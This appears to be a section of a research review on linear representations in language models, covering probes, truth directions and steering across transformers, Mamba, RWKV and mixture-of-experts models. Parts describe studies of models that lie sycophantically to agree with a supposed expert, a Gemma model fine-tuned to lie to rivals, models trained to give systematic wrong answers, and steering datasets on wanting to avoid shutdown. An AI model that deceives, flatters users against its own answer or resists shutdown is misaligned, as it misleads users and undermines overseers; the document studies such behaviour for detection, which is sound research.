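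Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same kind of difference from the states and added it to the state. In one example, a state vector made from a single pair of prompts, "Use French" and "Write in English", switched RWKV's story about dogs to French. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. In the published version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) suggest that this is because changing the residual stream already alters the state.

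Paulo and colleagues also tested the tuned lens, which predicts the next token from a middle-layer activation by applying a linear map fitted for that layer and passing the result to the model's output layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's predictions were worse than those of Pythia, a transformer, at the same relative depth. The researchers attribute this to Mamba's use of the same token vectors for input and output, which makes its early layers decode as the current token instead of the next one.

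The knowledge probes are the most relevant test here. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard questions that mentioned Bob. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

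| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CCS, trained on all contexts | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means, sentiment task only | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The probing methods also failed in similar places on the two models. On both, CCS fell almost to chance when its training data mixed the two characters, and difference of means was near chance on modular addition and squaring. Mamba's small advantage comes from one pair of models, so it is weak evidence that Mamba is easier to probe.

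### Facts, names and Othello boards in Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, both trained on the Pile. They copied activations between prompts about different subjects, such as Michael Jordan and Pelé. In Mamba, this strongly affected the answer at two places: the subject's last token in early and middle layers, and the prompt's last token in later layers. Earlier work had found the same pattern in GPT models.

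They then fitted the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations such as country to capital. The maps reproduced the answer for more than half of the subjects in 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models, the maps failed when a relation had many possible answers. If the training data determine which relations become linear, the two models should have similar totals, as they do here, but the totals don't show whether the same relations succeeded in both.

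Experiments with names provide causal evidence for linear representations in Mamba. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested the 370-million-parameter model on sentences in which two of three friends give something to the third, whom the model must name. At the input to the state-space part of layer 39 (of 48), they subtracted the average vector for one name and added the average for another. This edit changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. The vectors were largely interchangeable among the first three name positions, but much less so between a name's first mention and its second. The layer's convolution shifts each name one token forward, so a probe at this point should read the token after the name.

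The evidence from Othello is thinner. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso mention a 2024 experiment by A. Torres that applied linear probes to Mamba, but they don't give its accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a retest on a transformer, a linear probe for black and white discs reached 74.5% accuracy, below a baseline that uses only where players placed discs and ignores all the flips. A Mamba probe would have to beat this baseline to show that the model tracks the board.

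Jiang found a case in Mamba where an erasure test missed a redundant copy of the information being erased. Jiang fine-tuned the 130-million-parameter Mamba to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. Removing a probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02%, but a new probe could still read the answer from what was left. Similarly, deleting the first number in an activation of the form (y, y) defeats a probe that reads that number but leaves y in the second. When Jiang removed directions one at a time until no linear probe worked, the model lost almost all of its accuracy.

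### Reading the raw state

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) tested whether the recurrent state of Mamba-130M, which every token passes through, can serve as a summary of a sentence. Wagh and Singh trained a small classifier with a hidden layer on the state after the last token to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In each of the three runs, it gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. The same kind of classifier did find some signal in the average of the model's token outputs.

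Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the states pointing in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 (an angle of less than one degree). This can't be the whole explanation, because token outputs taken at intervals through the text on another dataset were just as nearly parallel, yet classifiers on such outputs did not fail on grammar. Wagh and Singh also averaged the 16 numbers that Mamba stores for each channel of its state, which may have discarded the information. The model itself weights those numbers differently at each token through Cₜ.

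The raw state still held a good deal of information about at least one concept, sentiment. It gave 79.0% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews in a single run, compared with 84.4% for the averaged token outputs. For this small model, the outputs are therefore a better place for a probe.

### A code that uses size instead of direction

In some recurrent networks, the state doesn't store information along separate directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports this for gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of recurrent network, trained to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them. In the smallest networks, each token had the same direction at every position, and its position determined the length of the vector.

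Suppose token a is (1, 0) and token b is (0, 1), and the network adds the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of that:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

To decode (0.1, 1), the network takes the larger number, which gives b. It then subtracts (0, 1), which leaves (0.1, 0), so the second token is a.

A linear probe can find the first token but not the second. The four states lie on a straight line, so the probe can only set a threshold along it. When the states are ordered by their first number (0, 0.1, 1, 1.1), their second tokens are b, a, b and a, so no single threshold separates the a's from the b's. The effect of an edit also depends on its size, not just its direction. Adding (−0.1, 0.1) to the state for "a, a" changes the second token to b, while adding the larger vector (−1, 1) in the same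 direction changes the first token instead.

A GRU can produce this code through its gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In the small networks, all the gates closed together gradually, so each token entered at a smaller magnitude than the one before. In the largest networks, individual gates closed sharply at different times, which gave each position its own part of the state.

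Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by editing the states and checking whether the network then repeated the intended sequence:

| What the edit assumes | 64 numbers in state | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A size for each position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

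Editing by size also worked in the large networks, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses such a code. The evidence that the small networks use one comes from the failure of the linear edits and from tests of other probes. In networks with a hidden state of 64 numbers, even a probe with a hidden layer could not decode the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one token at a time could.

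This is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but it has limited bearing on large language models. The code suits a sequence that the network will read back in order, because each token must be removed before those stored at smaller magnitudes can be read. A language model needs to read a fact or a sentiment without first decoding everything else. The GRUs also used linear codes once they had enough capacity. Csordás and colleagues reply that language models have limited capacity too, given how many features they store. They expect that such codes could arise in transformers and state-space models, but tested neither.

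### Where in the network the probes work best

Hoang and colleagues compared depth across 21 models: six transformers, nine state-space or other recurrent models, and six hybrids. Each prompt contained either 35 key–value pairs or 13 documents, followed by a question. They used a linear probe on the prompt's last token to identify the answer's position, out of 11 possible positions for the pairs and 7 for the documents.

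In all 42 combinations of model and task, accuracy peaked before the output layer, and in 35 it peaked between one third and two thirds of the way through the model. The exceptions don't divide simply by architecture. Accuracy peaked late in a transformer, Qwen2.5-32B (relative depths of 0.70 and 0.86), and early in two Mamba-2 models on the document task (0.16 and 0.25).

The designs differed much more in accuracy. The middle columns below are for answers in the middle of the prompt. The averages leave out Qwen2.5-32B because of its size.

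| Design | Pairs, all positions | Pairs, middle | Documents, middle | Documents, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 94.2% | 88.2% | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| State-space and recurrent | 65.0% | 40.7% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
| Hybrids | 99.0% | 98.2% | 43.2% | 60.1% |
| Guessing | 9.1% | 9.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

A fixed-size state probably explains much of the gap, because traces of earlier tokens fade as new ones arrive, whereas attention can access those tokens directly. In a comparison that supports this explanation, Mamba-2 2.7B reached a peak accuracy of 79.8% on the pairs, while a version with added attention layers, trained on the same dataset, reached 99.9%. Position in a prompt differs from truth or sentiment, though, and Mamba did as well as a transformer on the sentiment task of Paulo and colleagues.

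In Jiang's small models, the best depth also seemed to depend on the task. For odd and even counts, Mamba's layers were hard to read until the last one, while the transformer's became readable gradually. For the nesting depth of brackets, the transformer was fully readable from its first layer, while Mamba became so gradually. In the pretrained models Jiang studied, the most readable layer came several blocks after the one where erasure did the most damage. A peak in probe accuracy therefore doesn't locate the layer where the model most depends on the information.

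### Experts and routers

In mixture-of-experts models, splitting the MLP into experts may make its neurons easier to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained probes for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, in 12 models. Each probe could use only 1 to 64 neurons. Probes in experts often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many, while probes in ordinary MLPs did much worse with one. The pattern was weaker in Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

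The comparison favours the experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any layer and any expert, which gives them 6,144 experts to choose from in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 48 MLPs in an ordinary transformer of the same depth. They also test each expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it, which could raise the scores by itself. If 90% of those tokens had the concept, a probe that always predicted the concept would score 0.95 on F1, the accuracy measure they use. The results still show that the router and the expert's neurons together separate many concepts well.

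Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) intervened on the router instead in *What MoE Routing Controls*. For each concept, they found the expert at each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B to which the router most often sent the concept's words. They then raised those experts' router scores while the model wrote about something else. To rule out word repetition, they used Chinese words to choose the experts for religion and measured the effect in English.

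Rerouting raised the probability of English religious words to 7.1 times its level with randomly chosen experts, but only from 0.12% to 0.83%. The ratio for money was 3.6, but the model didn't write more words about money. Of nine concepts, only religion and money showed strong effects, and the effect on emotion was unreliable. Rerouting changed format much more. Sending the colon in a line of Python code to the experts that normally handle clock times raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%.

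These interventions were strong, raising the top expert's weight from its normal value of about 0.42 to about 0.96. The religion experts still had an effect at a weight of 0.42, but had none at an equal share of 0.125. The religion effect was also weaker in Qwen1.5-MoE and absent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Neither study tested for truth or sentiment directions in the residual stream, so neither shows whether those directions exist in Mixtral, DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen's mixture-of-experts models. A truth direction worked well in Qwen3-32B, but that model is a dense transformer. GPT-OSS does use experts, but the geographical probes on it were nonlinear and were applied after fine-tuning. Lie-detection probes on very large mixture-of-experts models are closer evidence, but those models also differ in size from the ones in earlier work. Mixture-of-experts transformers keep attention and the residual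 stream, so there is no obvious reason for the directions to be missing. A direct test would run the same labelled statements through a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model from the same family.

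## How far a single truth direction reaches

Most truth probes from 2022 to 2024 dealt with short statements of fact, such as which country a city is in. Researchers have since tested probes in Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models on sums, fiction, moral judgements, flattery and long conversations. A probe trained on simple facts should work on all of these if models have one direction for truth in general, but only on some if they represent several kinds of truth separately.

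### Negation in stronger models and later layers

Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probing methods for failures on negated statements, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Mistral 7B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. In the stronger models, linear probes did as well as a network with three hidden layers, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of probe. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold.

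They also used only one layer per model, layer 12 in the case of Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues showed how much the choice of layer matters by training a probe on plain city statements at every layer of that model. From layer 4 onwards, the probe classified held-out plain statements almost perfectly. But its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4–10, and it started to classify both plain and negated statements correctly only in the middle layers.

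The change fits the two truth directions of Bürger and colleagues, since such a probe handles negation only where the general direction is stronger than the one that flips under negation. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional account describes a transitional stage in the network, not a general property of truth directions.

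Bao and colleagues' results may have the same limitation. A topic that failed at layer 12 might have succeeded a few layers later, so some of the difference between models may reflect how far each model was through this transition at the chosen layer.

Probes trained on single statements also beat chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy was higher in more capable models. Bao and colleagues then tested the probes on exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) and trivia questions. They consider this transfer good, and on MMLU the probes did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Poulis and colleagues describe the transfer to these questions as weaker than the transfer to logical variations.

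Bao and colleagues used the probe to filter answers to trivia questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that the probe classified as true, which raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% to 64.1%. Their figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether truth directions extend to statements whose truth a model has to work out. They ran nine tasks on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The last column describes Llama 3.1 8B.

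| Task | Example of the form | Layers where a probe for the task starts to work well |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Rome is in Italy. | Early to middle |
| Negated fact | Rome is not in Peru. | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Rome is in Italy and Lima is in Peru. | Early to middle |
| Counting, 2 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Milan. | Early to middle |
| Counting, 5 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Lima, Milan, Oslo, Cairo. | Late, and less accurate |
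| Two counts, 6 cities | Exactly 2 are in Italy and 1 in Peru: … | Late, and less accurate |
| One operation | 20 + 15 = 35 | Late |
| Two operations | (20 + 15) − 5 = 30 | Late, and less accurate |
| Three operations | (20 + 15) / (9 − 2) = 5 | Late, and less accurate |

With two cities, a model can check two facts without counting. Accuracy dropped when the list reached three cities, and longer lists lowered it only slightly more. The limit was about the same for all four models.

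These failures can have different causes. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't do a three-step sum before it starts writing, its activations contain no true-or-false judgment for a probe to detect. The harder statements were also longer, which may have lowered accuracy too.

Transfer between tasks is more informative. On five-city lists at layer 25, a probe trained on those lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57. So the activations held information about the truth of five-city lists that the two-city probe's direction missed. But a probe trained on one-step sums reached 0.96 on the three kinds of simple city statement. Arithmetic and geography have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false, so this is good evidence for a shared direction.

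Asking the model to judge the statement changed the probe directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, but transfer from arithmetic improved. Probes trained on one-step sums reached 1.0 on simple city statements, and those trained on two-step sums reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly for probes trained on counting.

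Some of this change probably comes from where the probe reads. When the prompt ends with "Answer:", the last token is where the model prepares its reply, and Marks and Tegmark had found that the end of a statement and the point of reply play different roles. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the originals. The wording also matters, because replacing the question with an unrelated phrase changed the directions less and did not improve transfer in the same way.

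### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. Their statements were definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical, fictional (Peter Pan can fly) or ethical. In the chat model Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

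They then tested sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked the model exam questions to find out its answers, then asked them again with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the expert's option, they counted the reply as a lie. In the honest examples, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

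Truth probes scored only about 0.55 on this test, and about the same on a second one, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In the second test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because those statements broke the instruction. The second result is weaker evidence against a truth direction, because a perfect probe for literal truth would score 0 with the labels reversed.

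Assistant training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other false statements. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The drop is less certain in Qwen 2.5, where it appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in representation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

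Sycophancy may involve more than one internal representation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that its probes for agreeing with false facts and for agreeing with opinions were more similar in Gemma 3 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that sycophancy and factual lying involved largely the same attention heads across twelve models, but the two behaviors could share heads without sharing a direction.

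### Why two good truth probes can look unrelated

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine similarity of their weights. By this measure, most of Ying and colleagues' probes were nearly perpendicular, even the definitional and empirical ones, which transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary. For probes a and b, their measure is

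cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test set.

Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The probes (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.6. Weighting each term by its variance changes the similarity to (1 − 0.04) / (1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.92. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second number, which hardly varies, so they rank most statements in a similar order.

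Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary one. Since aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the weighted measure is the correlation between those scores on the test set. So if b was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow b's will also do well. However, the measure can't predict transfer to a new kind of lie, because fitting b requires labelled examples of it.

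This also affects the results on instructions, because Poulis and colleagues used ordinary cosine similarity. Their nearly perpendicular directions don't by themselves show that the model represents truth differently when asked to judge it. At some layers, probes trained without the instruction did much worse when the instruction was present, which is better evidence of a difference.

### One direction or a sum of several

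Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their kinds of truth and lying, and it did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of data often fail to find it.

But a probe can work in every domain even if the model has no general representation of truth. Suppose factual truth changes only the first number in an activation, and honesty towards an expert changes only the second. The direction (1, 0) then has an AUROC of 1 on facts and, if the first number is constant across the sycophancy examples, 0.5 on sycophancy. If the second number is also constant across the factual examples, (1, 1) has an AUROC of 1 on both, even though the model has two unrelated features. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

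Their steering experiment gives it some support. On 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability Llama 3.1 8B gave to the correct answer with the probability it gave to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with directions specific to one kind of data raised the log of the correct-to-wrong ratio by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. So although the general direction can be decoded, the model apparently doesn't rely on it to answer questions.

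These effects are small, a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 7% in the ratio, and they come from one layer of one model. Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects when Llama 2 judged statements as true or false. A direction might affect how a model judges statements without affecting how it recalls answers.

Ying and colleagues also erased whatever a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then trained new probes on what remained. The new probes still worked perfectly on the other kinds they were trained on, but each now transferred to only some kinds. Different kinds of truth therefore seem to share directions in overlapping groups. When they removed the shared directions, Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked for only one kind.

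Even plain facts may not all share one truth direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini compared the most prominent direction among true–false differences with an ordinary linear probe. CounterFact pairs facts with false alternatives, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

| Statements | AUROC, most prominent direction | AUROC, linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
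| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when a model doesn't know the facts. The table supports this only weakly, because a linear probe also reads a single direction. The gap measures how much worse the most prominent difference separates the classes than a direction trained to do so, not how many dimensions truth occupies. The gap for CounterFact is also only 0.011 larger than for well-known facts, which is within sampling error.

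Vicidomini reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as knowledge increases, but the results for 14 small models don't consistently show this. The pattern holds for the two Llama 3.2 models, while in Gemma 2 2B the chat version had slightly fewer known facts than the base version and a much smaller gap (0.007 compared with 0.098). Knowledge is a better guide to how well a linear probe can detect truth than to the size of the gap. From the 0.5B to the 3B base model of Qwen 2.5, the share of known facts rose from 28% to 38%, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.88.

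Mixing different kinds of material affected the gap much more. Vicidomini also fitted a separate truth direction for each of 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer. The pattern of similarities among these directions had an average correlation of 0.80 between models, after correcting for noise and excluding relations that a model knew poorly. The differences between truth directions are therefore fairly consistent across families, which would be surprising if they were only errors in fitting one universal direction.

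The evidence favours several partly shared truth directions over a single one or a set of unrelated ones. A probe trained on simple facts can work on a wide range of plain assertions, at least in larger models and at suitable layers, but this is little evidence that it will detect a kind of lie missing from its training data.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation develops. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each answered both ways, and trained a probe on the answer token to separate factual answers from false ones. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, factual and false answers swapped sides along the probe's direction.

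The probe might have been tracking the answer the model was expected to give rather than the factual answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data and looked for a direction that worked both with and without these prompts.

This direction also reversed in longer conversations. In one scripted conversation, the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Afterwards, answers to general science questions were still on the correct sides, but answers about chakras had switched sides. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, so the direction had changed along with what the model would say. A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect, though the correct answers there are more debatable.

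Both conversations were scripts that the researchers replayed as if Gemma had written them. When a script had two models arguing about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is playing a role, not that its knowledge has changed. The reversals were weaker in the 12B model and mostly absent in the 4B model. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal, but was too inaccurate on the other questions for a fair test.

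Steering also became unreliable. A direction that pushed Gemma towards "yes" in an empty conversation pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, but not after the conversation about consciousness.

A reversed probe doesn't show that a model has lost track of the truth. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true value and the expected answer always match with allies, so a probe trained on those cases could be tracking either. If it ranks the expected answers perfectly with rivals, its AUROC for the truth is 0, because the two are always opposite there.

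In a Gemma 2 9B model trained to lie to rivals, a probe trained only on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival cases, while a probe trained on both kinds of case had an AUROC of 1.000. Jayabahu found similar contrasts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. But the prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it.

Lampinen and colleagues tried to separate truth from the expected answer by training a probe on opposite-day prompts, but the direction it found still reversed during role-play. They did not train it on role-play conversations, so it remains unknown whether a probe trained on both would find a stable direction.

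## Larger sets of concepts and the reliability of steering

Truth, sentiment, place and date may be unusually easy cases. Researchers probably chose them because they expected to find them, and a concept that no probe could decode was less likely to appear in a paper. A fairer test would choose a long list of concepts in advance and report every result.

### 1,036 pairs of opposites

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) listed 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as warmth and coldness, or admitting and hiding an error, and defined each pair in a sentence or two. Two language models wrote pairs of stories with the same characters and situation, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. They wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, across five languages and ten genres. The 2.07 million stories cost about $500 in total.

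The researchers ran the stories through the base and chat versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and took the difference of means for each pair. They followed the method used in the work on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, except that they compared each concept with a named opposite instead of the average of all the other concepts.

The resulting vectors worked on kinds of story that were missing from their training data. When the researchers left out one language, one genre or one of the two story-writing models, the median AUROC on the omitted stories was at least 0.993 in all three families. Good classification needed far fewer stories than a stable direction did. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC was 0.81–0.93, but vectors from two separate samples had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories, the AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and the cosine similarity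 to 0.91–0.93.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because word choice alone is almost enough to tell the two sets of stories apart. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached a median AUROC of 0.986 on the English stories. For ten concept pairs, the researchers replaced the 60 words that best distinguished the stories with neutral nouns and extracted the vectors again. Eight of the new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94–0.98 with the originals, so those eight don't depend on a few words, though they may still reflect many smaller differences in vocabulary.

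Scherbakov and colleagues also searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages. For each concept, they had another model check whether the marked passages in the top-scoring texts expressed it. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every family, and about 99% had at least 16. However, only about half of the top-scoring texts passed the check, and the search can't measure how many examples the vectors missed.

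Which concepts did worst depends on the measure. Specialised programming concepts and attempts to get around safety rules produced the fewest natural examples, perhaps because such texts are rare. When vectors from separate samples of stories were compared, truthfulness–lying, egoism–altruism, loyalty–betrayal and goal alignment–misgeneralisation were among the 5% of pairs with the lowest agreement in every family. So at least one concept related to a well-known one, truth, was not a favourable case, although these stories concern whether a character lies, not whether a sentence is true. Agreement was generally lower when the two sides of a pair used similar words. The ranking of pairs was almost the same in all three families, with rank correlations of 0.91–0.96.

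Many of the 1,036 pairs have similar vectors, so they are not independent tests. In Qwen3 8B, the vector for warmth–coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the one for empathy–indifference. When every vector is scaled to length 1, six directions account for 64% of the total squared length. The largest accounts for 24% and separates good from bad, with earning trust and collaboration at one end and exploitation at the other. The same six directions appear in Llama and Gemma. A large part of the set therefore shares something close to the familiar sentiment direction. The study extends the evidence well beyond a few hand-picked concepts, but only to traits, values and behaviours whose opposites can be named.

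To test steering, the researchers gave the chat models neutral prompts for 1,035 of the pairs and added or subtracted the vector as the models wrote. A judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (c), relevance to the prompt (r) and fluency (f). The overall score was

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f), or 0 if any rating was 0.

At each model's best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. These are all below 1.5, the score for a fluent, relevant response that expresses the concept only weakly. At the highest strength, steering towards the opposite concept also made 47% of Qwen's responses highly repetitive, compared with 19% of Llama's and 2% of Gemma's.

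### Difficulty, politics and reasoning

Other studies cover fewer concepts but test them in more models or on different material. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek variants, to predict how hard a problem is. The table gives the best rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty on held-out problems.

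| Problems | Source of difficulty ratings | Best correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC mathematics competitions | Human results | 0.88 | DeepSeek-Llama 70B |
| Codeforces programming contests | Human results | 0.81 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| GSM8K school mathematics | Language models' results | 0.58 | Llama 3.1 70B |

Qwen2.5 72B also reached 0.88 on the AMC problems. The best DeepSeek model is a Llama model with further training, so it adds little independent evidence. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models. But the two sets of ratings cover different problems, and school exercises may vary less in difficulty than competition problems.

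They also steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the difficulty direction. Steering towards "easy" raised its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while steering towards "hard" mostly lowered it. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached its output limit, while the steered model wrote code and got the right answer. Steering clearly affects the output, but accuracy may have improved because steering prevented repetition and encouraged code, not because it changed the model's representation of the problem's difficulty.

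Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein (2025) reported linear representations of political perspective in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, which cover two families because Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) takes such evidence to suggest that a model's ideology is more than a surface pattern in text, but showing this would require a word-only baseline like the one for the stories. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) divides politics into several dimensions and learns a separate vector for each. Researchers have also reported a direction for whether a chat model refuses a request.

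Further training can change a direction while leaving the concept just as easy to decode. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained further by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The data were 200 questions that require reasoning and 200 of similar length that require recalling a fact. In both models, the best probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.00. But the cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 near the middle of the network.

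A classifier based only on words reached 0.991 on these questions, so the direction may separate mathematics from trivia and have little to do with reasoning. The low cosine similarity also doesn't show that the old direction would fail in the new model, since some of Ying and colleagues' truth probes transferred well despite being nearly perpendicular. Applying the old direction to the new model's activations would test this more directly.

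### How often steering works

An average steering score can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the effect on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and opinions, such as wanting to avoid shutdown or being politically liberal.

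In each question, one answer matches the behaviour and the other doesn't. Tan and colleagues subtracted the mean activation at the non-matching answers from the mean at the matching answers, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations on new prompts at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then measured how much the model's score for the matching answer exceeded its score for the other. Steerability is the slope of that gap against the strength. If the gap rises steadily from −1 to 2 over this range, steerability is 1. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

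Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better for some behaviours when the matching answer was "A", and for others when it was "B". The researchers had already balanced the letters in the training examples, so balancing doesn't solve this problem.

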